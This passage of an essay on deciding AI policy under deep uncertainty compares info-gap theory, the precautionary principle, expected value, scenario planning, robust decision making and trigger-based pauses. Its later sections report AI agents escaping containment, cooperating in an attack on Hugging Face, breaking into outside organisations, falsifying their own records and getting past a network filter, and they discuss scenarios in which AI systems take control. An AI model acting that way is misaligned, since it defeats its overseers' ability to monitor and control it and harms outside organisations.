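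Suppose the government's best estimate of *q* is 0.05 and it requires an expected value of at least 20. Proceeding meets the requirement until *q* reaches about 0.19, so its robustness is about 0.14. Staged deployment meets it until *q* reaches 0.34, so its robustness is 0.29, and the government should choose stages. If the government instead requires 45, robustness falls to about 0.05 for proceeding and 0.04 for stages, and the ranking reverses. Officials must therefore decide what counts as good enough before they can use the method. The theory also has a measure of "opportuneness", or whether an option can exploit a pleasant surprise.

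The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. His main objection, in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, is that the method is local. It searches outwards from one estimate, which is likely to be poor under severe uncertainty, and stops at the first failure. He also argues that the theory is just a special case of maximin.

To illustrate the objection, suppose planners think the time horizon of AI systems could take anywhere from 60 to 400 days to double, and their best guess is 130. Policy A works if the doubling time is between 100 and 160 days, and policy B works if it is between 110 and 400. A is sure to work if the guess is off by no more than 30 days, but B only if it is off by no more than 20, so A ranks higher under info-gap. Yet B works across 290 of the 340 days in the range, and A across only 60.

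A defender can reply that the planners have no better estimate, and that counting days treats every doubling time as equally plausible. This reply is fair when an engineer has measured a cracked beam and wants to know how far off the measurement could be. It is less persuasive for AI, where people usually disagree about the estimate itself. Methods that search the whole range, such as robust decision making, avoid this problem.

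### The precautionary principle

Governments have a looser rule for such situations, the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the basic idea as "better safe than sorry" and gives asbestos as an example of what happens without it. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

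The principle has more than 20 published definitions, which differ in strength.

- In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the best-known version.
- In its strong form, the mere possibility of serious harm is a reason to act, whatever the cost. Many versions also require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe.

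In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio observes that precaution is well established in the European Union's environmental law, but that regulation of digital technology mostly follows innovation instead of directing it.

The weak form is hard to reject but gives no guidance on what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous the objection that the strong form forbids every option. If the government adopts the AI agents, they might wrongly cut off thousands of families. If it keeps the old system, late payments might push other families into debt. A staged trial might cause some of both harms. Nobody can rule out serious harm from any of the three options, so the strong form forbids them all. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* calls this the principle's potential "paralysing effect".

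Supporters sometimes answer that the principle applies only to new activities. But whether an option counts as new often depends on how someone describes it. Burning coal, for example, can be described as an old activity or as an unprecedented experiment on the atmosphere.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has a better answer, which is to limit the principle. In a 2006 paper he allowed governments to follow maximin only when four conditions hold together:

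1. they have no reliable information about the probabilities;
2. they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have results that they cannot accept;
4. the threats they are considering are realistic.

These conditions do prevent paralysis. In the benefits example, the condition about gains probably fails, because claimants would care about the 40 to 60 units that staged deployment offers and halting does not. All four conditions might hold for a company deciding whether to publish a downloadable model that contains detailed information about dangerous viruses, when it could publish a nearly identical model without that information. The company would give up little by choosing the second model, and it could not recall the first if someone used it to cause an epidemic.

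However, Gardiner's principle covers few decisions. It is of little help in the dispute over whether to slow AI development in general, because people who hope AI will find a cure for their illness care very much about the gains. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that no single rule captures what careful people do, and uses navigation as an example. A ship's crew posts lookouts, slows down in fog and carries lifeboats, and none of these precautions is a stronger or weaker version of another. Similarly, the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research organisation, argues that precaution towards an uncertain technology need not mean a ban.

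### Precaution and innovation

Opponents of precaution propose the innovation principle instead. Under its weak form, governments should count what society loses when a rule delays or prevents a useful technology. Under its strong form, often called permissionless innovation, they should allow new technologies by default until someone makes a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares this default to a green light and the precautionary one to a red light, with hybrids in between.

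Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a working paper that has not been through peer review, argues that the weak forms are compatible. A regulator can make two mistakes: block a harmless product, at a cost of *B*, or permit a harmful one, at a cost of *A*. Suppose it tests each product and gets a score. Harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*, and in both groups individual scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator minimises the expected cost of its mistakes if it blocks every product that scores above

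*x** = *d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(*P*(harmless) × *B*) / (*P*(harmful) × *A*)]

Suppose one product in ten is harmful, *d* is 1, and wrongly blocking a product costs 1 unit.

| Cost of wrongly permitting a product | Threshold *x** | What the regulator should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | −6.4 | Block it without waiting for the test |
| 9 | 0.5 | Test it and act on the score |
| 0.009 | 7.4 | Permit it without waiting for the test |

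Virtually every product scores between −6.4 and 7.4, so in the extreme cases the test can't change the decision. Kaivanto equates blocking without delay with weak precaution, and permitting without delay with the weak innovation principle. Both principles follow from the same formula with different values for the losses, so a regulator can accept both without contradiction. The strong forms conflict because each gives one kind of loss so much weight that no amount of the other could outweigh it.

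Better science, by raising *d*, would let the regulator approve more of the harmless products. If *d* rises to 4, the threshold in the 9,000-unit case moves from −6.4 to about 0.27, and about 61 per cent of harmless products would pass. If *d* is close to zero, even a slight imbalance between the expected costs leads the regulator to approve or reject almost everything. People who don't trust the tests will therefore split between wanting a ban and wanting no restrictions, depending on which mistake they think is worse.

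The argument shows that the weak principles don't contradict each other, but it is less useful to people who are deeply uncertain. The regulator needs to know how common harmful products are and how bad each mistake would be, and Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing groups will dispute those figures. He recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under a regulator's supervision, for products with a known purpose. He doubts that his model can justify them for general-purpose AI models, since nobody can list all the uses of such a model, let alone estimate how bad each mistake would be. So the method could help a regulator judge software that sorts X-rays, but not the language model that software might be built on.

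### The case for best guesses

Bayesians think people should use expected value even when the probabilities are shaky. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, accepts that scientists can't yet supply firm probabilities, but says "we have to do the best we can" and assign probabilities anyway (quoted in Hopster, 2021, *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*).

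One argument for this is that people who avoid probabilities may be acting on odds they would never defend. If the mixed future has a probability of 0.3, halting has the highest expected value only when the probability of the severe future is above 0.5. Few advisers who favour halting would agree to a probability that high. They may give losses more weight than an expected-value calculation would, as Buchak allows, but then they should say how much more.

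Another argument against using a range of probabilities is that it can lead people to turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga showed this with an example about bets, which also works for policies. Suppose a ministry thinks the chance that AI will transform office work by 2040 is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. One training programme gains 15 if that happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. A second programme does the opposite. Together they gain 5 whatever happens. But if the ministry judges each programme separately by its worst-case expectation, it gets −7.5 for the first and −5 for the second, and rejects both. It would avoid this mistake by considering the programmes together, so the example mainly counts against applying the rule one decision at a time, although large governments usually do decide that way.

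A Bayesian can also work out whether more research is worth the money. Suppose the government treats every value of *q* between 0.02 and 0.30 as equally likely. The average is 0.16, which gives staged deployment an expected result of 38, compared with 28 for proceeding. If the government could learn *q* first, it would switch to proceeding whenever *q* was below 0.11. This would raise its expected result by about 3 units, so a study that cost more than that would not be worth commissioning.

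Hopster thinks that possible catastrophes with very uncertain probabilities create a dilemma for this kind of analysis. Analysts can't reach a precise recommendation if they include these catastrophes, but they ignore what matters most if they leave them out. He thinks best guesses don't solve the problem because they give a false impression of precision.

He is right about false precision. Readers of a report that printed only "38 to 28" would not know that both figures came from the middle of a very wide range. But analysts can reach useful conclusions without a precise probability, as when halting did worse than stages at every *q* from 0.02 to 0.30. They can also report the threshold, because a minister learns more from being told to proceed only if the chance of severe harm is below 11 per cent than from any single expected value.

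### Which possibilities deserve a column

The example had three futures because whoever drew up the table chose three. *The precautionary principle* argues that precaution is best understood as advice about this earlier step of choosing which futures to include. The advice is to represent all the potential outcomes properly, including the scientifically uncertain ones. Taken literally, that would allow any disaster anyone can imagine into the table.

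Suppose a pamphlet warns that a hidden machine intelligence will punish any country that chooses a certain option, causing a loss of 10,000 units. If the government takes this seriously, it must add a fourth column, with −10,000 for that option and 0 for the others. The table shows what happens if the pamphlet names whichever option a rule had picked.

| Rule | Original choice | Effect of the pamphlet |
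| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Halt | Switches to stages, however unlikely the story |
| Minimax regret | Stages | Switches to halting, however unlikely the story |
| Best worst-case expectation, *q* from 0.02 to 0.30 | Stages | Switches to halting if the story's probability could exceed about 0.24% |
| Info-gap, with *q* estimated at 0.05 and a requirement of 20 | Stages | None if planners leave the story out; otherwise stages fail the requirement once its probability exceeds about 0.3% |
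| Expected value, *q* = 0.05 | Proceed | None at odds of one in a billion, unless the loss exceeds about 12 billion units |

Rules that ignore probabilities let anyone with a frightening story dictate policy. The pamphlet has the least influence under expected value, but its author could still sway the result by claiming a larger harm. Amodio discusses "zero-infinity" risks, where the probability is close to zero and the damage immeasurably large. The product of the two depends on how fast the probability shrinks and the damage grows, and nobody knows either for an invented threat. One remedy is to notice that there is just as much evidence for the opposite story, in which the machine punishes countries that refuse the option, so the two stories cancel out in an expected value calculation.

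Most defenders of precaution require a minimum of evidence before a threat counts. Hopster applies this requirement first, and allows governments to accept weaker evidence for worse harms only after a threat has met it. His example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. The feared harm is enormous, but there is no credible scientific basis for it, so governments should not take its size into account.

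The minimum can't simply be a probability, because people can divide risks as finely as they like. Suppose a government ignores any risk below 0.01 per cent. It would consider a 1 per cent risk of a serious cyberattack, but if an official listed 1,000 equally likely versions of the attack, each would have a 0.001 per cent chance and the government would ignore them all.

A probability can also come from a bad model. The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson ask how to combine the probability that a model gives with the probability that the model is right. If we multiply them, less confidence in the model makes the threat look smaller, yet doubt about a model seems to be a reason for more caution. Hopster replies that multiplying is correct for a fixed outcome that is already the worst realistic case. This is true, but applying it requires us to know already which cases are realistic.

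Multiplying also leaves out what could happen if the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of an accident might be one in 100. The total chance is then about 11 in a million, ten of which come from the possibility of a flaw. Toby Ord and colleagues made this point in 2010. It matters for AI because an analysis of AI risks usually has much more than a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake.

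A better test may be whether there is evidence for each step of the story. Before July 2026, researchers had already seen models cheat on tests, and nobody doubted that programs on connected machines could exchange messages. A table based on those steps could have included a thousand agents cooperating to attack another company, even if its author thought the attack unlikely and many people would have found it far-fetched. The pamphlet fails this test because there is no evidence that its hidden intelligence exists.

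By the same test, the table should include a column for a catastrophe in which AI systems take control from people. Agents have escaped containment, worked together against their developer's intentions and falsified records. Nobody has seen them resist a determined effort to shut them down everywhere, so only argument supports that essential step. This evidence is enough to include the possibility but not to say how likely it is. Once it is included, the choice between proceeding and staging may depend on that probability.

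## Planning methods that do not depend on a forecast

If the best choice depends on a probability that nobody can supply, planners can look for a better option instead of arguing about the probability. One possibility is a robust policy, which performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Another is an adaptive policy, which starts with modest steps and changes when particular events occur. Planners developed methods for designing such policies mainly in defence, energy and water supply, and some now want to apply these methods to AI.

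### Scenario planning

A scenario is a detailed and consistent story about how the future might go. Planners write a few contrasting scenarios and ask how a proposed policy would fare in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office first developed in 2023. For the original set, its staff and more than 70 experts chose five factors that were both very important to the future of AI and very uncertain. For each factor, they drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

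For the 2026 edition, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely AI is used, which brought the number of axes to six: capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It then rewrote the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What else happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Legal, social and safety concerns limit its use, and few people lose their jobs |
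| Open Frontier | The same | Downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones, and criminals use them widely |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race each other, and systems with hidden goals gain control of critical services |

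Suppose a ministry plans to retrain clerical workers to supervise AI agents. The plan suits the Augmented Growth scenario, but in the Transformation Economy scenario most of the supervising jobs disappear too. Officials might respond by adding income support that doesn't depend on people finding office work. The office left any action by the British government out of the scenarios so that plans could be tested this way.

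The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method with more variables. It started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions and kept the nine that were most independent of each other. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories after comments from 20 experts.

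*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with several endings: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It places the scenarios on a chart whose axes are the speed of progress and how far a few developers dominate it. These axes are only a loose guide for readers, whereas the British scenarios were generated from their axes.

Discarding combinations can bias the test of a policy. For example, the Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A rule that excludes one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. A minister who used the remaining futures to test a ban on downloadable models would see the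 benefits of the ban more often than its costs. The published scenarios partly make up for this, because one ending of The Plateau has cheap open models and no catastrophe, but AI progress has stalled in that story.

The British set has a gap at the other end, because even its lowest score for capability means systems substantially more capable than today's. Departments therefore can't use it to test a policy against a complete halt in progress. The Government Office for Science also generally assumes that more capable systems lead to wider use, though it acknowledges that one could happen without the other.

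Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but wanted readers to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each future. Omitting likelihoods avoids an argument about dates that nobody can settle. However, a department that can prepare for only two of five futures gets no help choosing which two, and readers may assume that all five are equally likely.

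The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. It is harder to know whether the policies improved as a result. A review for the European Environment Agency found little research on how well scenarios work in practice.

Detailed scenarios also become outdated quickly. In The Plateau, finished in April 2025, a shortage of data and money has stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026. In September 2026, Epoch's index was still rising at about its usual rate. A plateau could still come later, but anyone using the scenario now would have to move its dates.

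### Robust decision making

A handful of scenarios may not include the combination of events that would make a policy fail. Robust decision making, a five-step method developed mostly at RAND, uses computers to test policies against hundreds or thousands of combinations.

1. Analysts list the policies under consideration.
2. They simulate each policy in many futures, which they create by varying the uncertain inputs to a model.
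3. They find the futures in which each policy fails, judged by a fixed standard or by its regret.
4. They describe those futures as simply as possible, usually with an algorithm that looks for what the failures have in common.
5. They revise the policies to deal with the failures, and run the simulation again.

Analysts using these methods start with the policies and work out what would make each one fail. People who disagree about the odds can still agree on those conditions. Traditional analysis instead starts with a forecast and picks the best policy for it.

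Suppose a company must have stronger safeguards ready before its AI agents' time horizon, now 12 hours, reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. The horizon might double every 3, 4.5 or 6.5 months, close to the three trends METR measured, and the safeguards might take 4, 8 or 12 months to build, which makes nine possible futures. Reaching 160 hours takes log₂(160/12), or about 3.7, doublings, so the company has about 11, 17 or 24 months.

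| When the company starts building | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 6.5 months | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Fails if building takes 12 months | Succeeds | Succeeds | 8 of 9 |
| In a year | Fails | Succeeds only if building takes 4 months | Succeeds | 4 of 9 |
| When the horizon reaches 40 hours | Succeeds only if building takes 4 months | Fails if building takes 12 months | Succeeds | 6 of 9 |
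| When the horizon reaches 20 hours | Fails if building takes 12 months | Succeeds | Succeeds | 8 of 9 |

The 40-hour trigger fails in exactly those futures where building takes longer than the two doublings from 40 hours to 160. A manager can use this rule without having seen the simulation. The 20-hour trigger leaves three doublings and fails in only one future.

Starting at 20 hours succeeds in the same eight futures as starting now, and it can save money. If AI progress stopped at 15 hours, a company waiting for the 20-hour trigger would have spent nothing on safeguards it turned out not to need.

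Every policy fails when the horizon doubles every 3 months and building takes 12 months, because the company has only about 11 months. The analysts might revise the policies in one of two ways.

- The company could do the first four months of work now, such as design and hiring, and the rest when the horizon reaches 40 hours. This raises the 40-hour trigger from 6 successes to 8.
- It could promise to hold back any model above 160 hours until the safeguards are ready. If it keeps the promise, every policy succeeds in all nine futures, but at a cost. In the worst future, the company would have to hold the model back for less than a month if it had started building at once, three months if it had started at 20 hours, six at 40 hours, and nearly 13 if it had waited a year.

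A score of 8 out of 9 doesn't mean an 89 per cent chance of success, because the analysts chose which futures to count. If they added a doubling time of two months, starting now would succeed in 9 futures out of 12. If they dropped the three-month doubling time, starting now would succeed in all six remaining futures. The rule about two doublings would stay the same either way, and such a rule is probably the most useful thing the method produces for deeply uncertain decisions.

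### Adaptive pathways and triggers

Adaptive pathways are plans made up of several possible actions, with rules for moving from one to the next. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would no longer be good enough, and choose a trigger that leaves time to prepare its replacement. In the Thames estuary, for example, planners maintain the existing flood defences and monitor the sea level to help decide when London will need a new barrier.

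The hard part is setting the trigger early enough. If an action stops working at a horizon of *H*, its replacement takes *m* months to prepare and the horizon doubles every *d* months, then preparation has to start by the time the horizon reaches

trigger = *H* × 2^(−*m*/*d*)

For the company's limit of 160 hours, the latest triggers that would work are:

| Time to build the safeguards | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 6.5 months |
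| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 63 hours | 86 hours | 104 hours |
| 8 months | 25 hours | 47 hours | 68 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 25 hours | 45 hours |

When the company began planning, the horizon was already 12 hours, past the 10-hour trigger. Shortening the work from 12 months to 8 would help more than a better forecast, because the company could then wait until the horizon reached 25 hours, even on the fastest trend.

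All this assumes the company can tell when the horizon reaches 20 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that the true value could have been well below 20 or well above 40. If the tests showed only half the true horizon, the 20-hour trigger would go off at a true horizon of 40 hours and succeed in six futures instead of eight. A two-month delay between reaching 20 hours and starting work would have the same effect. The company could choose a lower trigger, but then it would have more false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

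### RAND's advice

Defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the same way. They suggest that different policies should wait for different kinds of evidence.

| Policy area | When to act | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and safety | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
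| Research, computing and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Such investments take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Employment and welfare | When effects on jobs, wages or productivity appear | Governments can fit the response to the disruption they observe |

The advice on employment works only if disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept this and want governments to prepare retraining programmes and unemployment insurance beforehand, much as the company in the example could do its first four months of work early. But the evidence may also be ambiguous when it arrives. Suppose a European labour ministry had decided to act if AI cut young people's employment in exposed occupations by 10 per cent. It would struggle to tell whether that threshold had been reached, because the ifo Institute found a 14 per cent fall in Germany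 while Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young.

Sarma and colleagues also propose reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. For the software trigger, planners need to name the measure as well as the threshold, because different measures give different dates. If AI can now complete week-long tasks in METR's tests, and that length doubles every 110 days, it will reach two weeks in under four months. On real tasks at OpenAI, the length was only two or three hours in October. Reaching two weeks from there would take about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the same rate.

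Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues therefore want indicators to prompt a reassessment without committing anyone to a particular action.

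This makes sense for expensive or irreversible actions, but the reassessment takes time. If it took two months, the company's 20-hour trigger would succeed in six futures instead of eight. An organisation could avoid much of this delay by taking cheap, reversible steps automatically, such as starting to design safeguards, and reviewing only the expensive or irreversible ones.

Sarma and colleagues give priority to investments that would be useful whenever AGI arrived, including technical staff in government and the ability to test new systems. They note that a common argument for why governments should plan for early AGI, that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much, can justify almost any amount of spending. They also note that badly designed rules do harm nobody can measure, such as preventing research. They concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the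 preparations they favor won't be ready in time.

### Three ways to spread a decision over time

The philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn describes three strategies for extending a decision over time: postponing it, deciding provisionally and deciding in sequence. Nordström applies these strategies to government policy on AI.

Officials who postpone a decision can wait or look for information in the meantime. Nordström's example of postponement is a 2021 resolution in which the European Parliament invited the European Commission to consider a moratorium on face recognition by public authorities. The moratorium would last until the technology met standards on fundamental rights and its results were free of bias. She advises against relying on postponement alone, because much of the uncertainty about AI would remain afterwards.

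Before postponing a decision, officials should be able to say what they expect to learn during the delay. With face recognition they can, because researchers can measure how often a system misidentifies people from different groups. A company that waits a year to see how fast AI improves will also learn something, but in the safeguards example it learns too late in five of the nine futures. Delay can also be unfair, since it may harm people other than those it protects.

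Officials can decide provisionally by acting now and setting a time to reconsider. A government could license AI agents to handle benefit claims for two years, with the licence lapsing unless the government renewed it. Nordström thinks this strategy has potential for AI because it allows quick changes, but she warns that people may not commit to a policy that could soon end. Staff who expect the agents to be gone in two years may never learn to use them properly, and the trial would then fail for reasons unrelated to the technology. Conversely, if the agency dismisses its caseworkers during the trial, it may have to renew the licence despite poor results.

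Deciding in sequence means dividing a decision into linked parts and planning the later ones in advance. The government could let agents renew simple claims first, then let them handle disputed claims only if they make fewer errors than caseworkers do. It would keep the caseworkers until then. Nordström suggests applying this to AI policy as a whole by making rules for particular public uses before attempting a comprehensive law. She also recommends setting the criteria for revising a policy in advance, so that it doesn't change constantly.

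Planners who make a sequence of small decisions can miss dangers that arise only when the parts of a system interact. An agency that tested AI agents in one office at a time could miss cooperation like that of OpenAI's agents in July. The sequence should therefore include a test of the parts together before anyone relies on all of them.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies that develop AI have used triggers for several years, in policies that tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations wrote that a company that crossed one of its own thresholds without the required safeguards would in theory have to stop, but the centre was very unsure whether the company would find a way to continue.

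In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes company policies as containing "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" when safeguards are missing, but this no longer fits Anthropic's position on development.

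A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful competitor carries on. But if two evenly matched companies both followed Anthropic's new rule, neither would pause, because neither would have a significant lead. The rule would therefore not permit a pause when competition was strong, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

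The best case for capability triggers comes from OpenAI, whose safety policy sets a "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. On 7 August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach that level, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the level. It then released the model but restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold OpenAI had set in advance therefore changed its behaviour, and the company acted more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for confirmation.

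Other pauses followed incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty tests.

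In September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

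Incidents are easier to recognise than capability levels, which can remain in dispute, as they did between METR and Anthropic over automated research. But companies don't always notice incidents quickly. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The break-ins that Anthropic reported at the end of July dated back as far as April.

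In all these cases the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that outsiders can't easily check. Still, Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping its pledge, so companies will sometimes stop without having promised to. The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that companies will suspend some work for a few weeks after an alarming incident, but much weaker evidence that a company with a competitor close behind would stop for the three or six months that the safeguards example can require.

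### Using the methods on AI policy

Mengesha argues that companies should apply robust decision making to their safety policies, which focus on preventing accidents and provide too little guidance on what to do if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's computers but be unable to improve itself further. Existing policies have no explicit trigger for such a case, so companies and governments would have to agree on a response during the crisis.

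Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for a list of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also deposit money that they would lose if a trigger condition was met and they did nothing.

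The deposits would make triggers more binding than voluntary pledges, but someone would still have to decide whether a trigger had been met. Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A registry could give companies a common threshold to plan around, but nobody knows whether that threshold would be close to the point where the danger begins.

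The registry is only a proposal. Other supporters of these methods have suggested simulating how governments, companies and users would respond to each other, but full robust decision analyses of AI policies are hard to find.

The main obstacle is a shortage of validated models. A water company can simulate its reservoirs under thousands of combinations of rainfall and demand because engineers understand how reservoirs fill and can check the results against decades of records. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing rule would affect the number of AI accidents. The safeguards example avoids this problem only by being very simple. It assumes, for instance, that the time needed to build safeguards stays fixed as AI improves, although better AI would probably help engineers build them faster. Analysts could run 10,000 versions of the simulation without discovering this mistake, because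 every version would contain it. If several organisations used the same model, they would all make the same mistake.

The ranges are often arbitrary too. Nobody has shown that the horizon can't double in two months, or that safeguards can't take two years. Analysts can reduce this problem by reporting how far an input would have to change before a policy failed, as with the rule about two doublings. Readers can then apply their own range.

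No simulation can include a future that its designers didn't think of. The Government Office for Science published its new scenarios a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the bad end of the scenarios' security axis, AI systems often evade human control, so the scenarios did cover the general danger. But that description is much too broad for OpenAI to have predicted from it that agents it meant to keep apart would set up a message board.

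Some preparations help even against dangers that nobody has described. OpenAI could stop the training run in September without having predicted how an agent would get past the filter. A government with its own technical staff can assign them to a problem that none of its scenarios included. In both cases somebody has to notice the problem first, which can be harder when agents falsify parts of their own records, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

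## What deep uncertainty implies for ethics

If a policy works in eight possible futures but fails in a ninth, the people harmed by the failure are often not the people who chose the policy. We can't determine by simulation whether the choice was fair to them, because that is a moral question. Moral philosophers can't simply apply their usual theories either, because most of those deal with actions whose results we know beforehand.

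### Ethics for systems that do not exist yet

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify moral problems with a technology early enough to change its design or use. The philosopher Seth Lazar defends it for AI, and he thinks it is most useful where progress is fast, discoveries may quickly reach all of society, the best and worst outcomes lie far apart, and people have some influence over the outcome. Writers who expect AI to spread slowly would question whether its discoveries reach society quickly. Lazar answers that technology companies can deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update. An update gives people access to the model, but it doesn't change how a hospital or a court works.

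Critics object that people who discuss what powerful AI might do are repeating the marketing claims of the companies that sell it. They accuse anticipatory ethics of technological determinism, the belief that a technology's technical properties determine its social effects. They also point to a poor record of prediction. Lazar's examples include warnings that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated text would destroy democratic institutions by itself.

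Lazar replies that ethicists should make conditional claims instead of predicting how the world will turn out. His main example is AI agents that carry out tasks for users. He argues that if such agents soon work well, and if they enter an economy that a few large platform companies dominate, they will tend to concentrate power further. Someone who thinks agents are overhyped can accept this claim. The claim also isn't deterministic, because the outcome depends on who controls the platforms, and legislators can change that.

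But conditional claims, like scenarios published without likelihoods, don't indicate how probable each possibility is. A government that can't prepare for every possibility still needs forecasts to set its priorities.

Lazar credits anticipatory ethics with one clear success. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he thinks their warnings helped keep the harm smaller than readers of that research might have feared. This is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of his cases, such as face recognition that worked less well for some groups, also involve systems that already existed, and catching a fault early in such a system is valuable but easier than foreseeing one.

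Lazar also wants ethicists to look no further ahead than the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and the society that will use it. If both the technology and the society can vary freely, almost anything might follow. Nobody today can influence a hypothetical machine except by stopping AI research.

Lazar suspects that transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies within this limit. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within a decade, probably from companies that already lead the field and in systems built much like present ones. But such AI would by definition change the institutions that his method mostly holds fixed. His more modest proposals avoid this difficulty. For example, we can already ask a company that intends to build a superhuman system how citizens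 would keep democratic control over it. Philosophers can also work out which assumptions of existing moral theories would fail. Most theories rest on the assumption that people are roughly equal in ability and depend on each other, which might not hold for software agents that could copy and merge themselves.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) aim to model future developments accurately. Most of them worked at Google, which builds such assistants. They study the technology together with its users and the society around them, because they think a technology's moral character is clearest at the level of society. They accept that they will have missed some risks, and they recommend monitoring assistants after release.

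In their chapter on cooperation, Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants serving different users may fail to cooperate, leaving everyone worse off. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did harm by cooperating in the attack on Hugging Face. Gabriel and colleagues were right to study how agents interact, but a developer who prepared only for failures of cooperation would not have been prepared for this attack.

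### Imposing a risk that nobody can measure

According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional risk analysts often define a risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Analysts can't calculate risk defined this way when nobody knows the probability.

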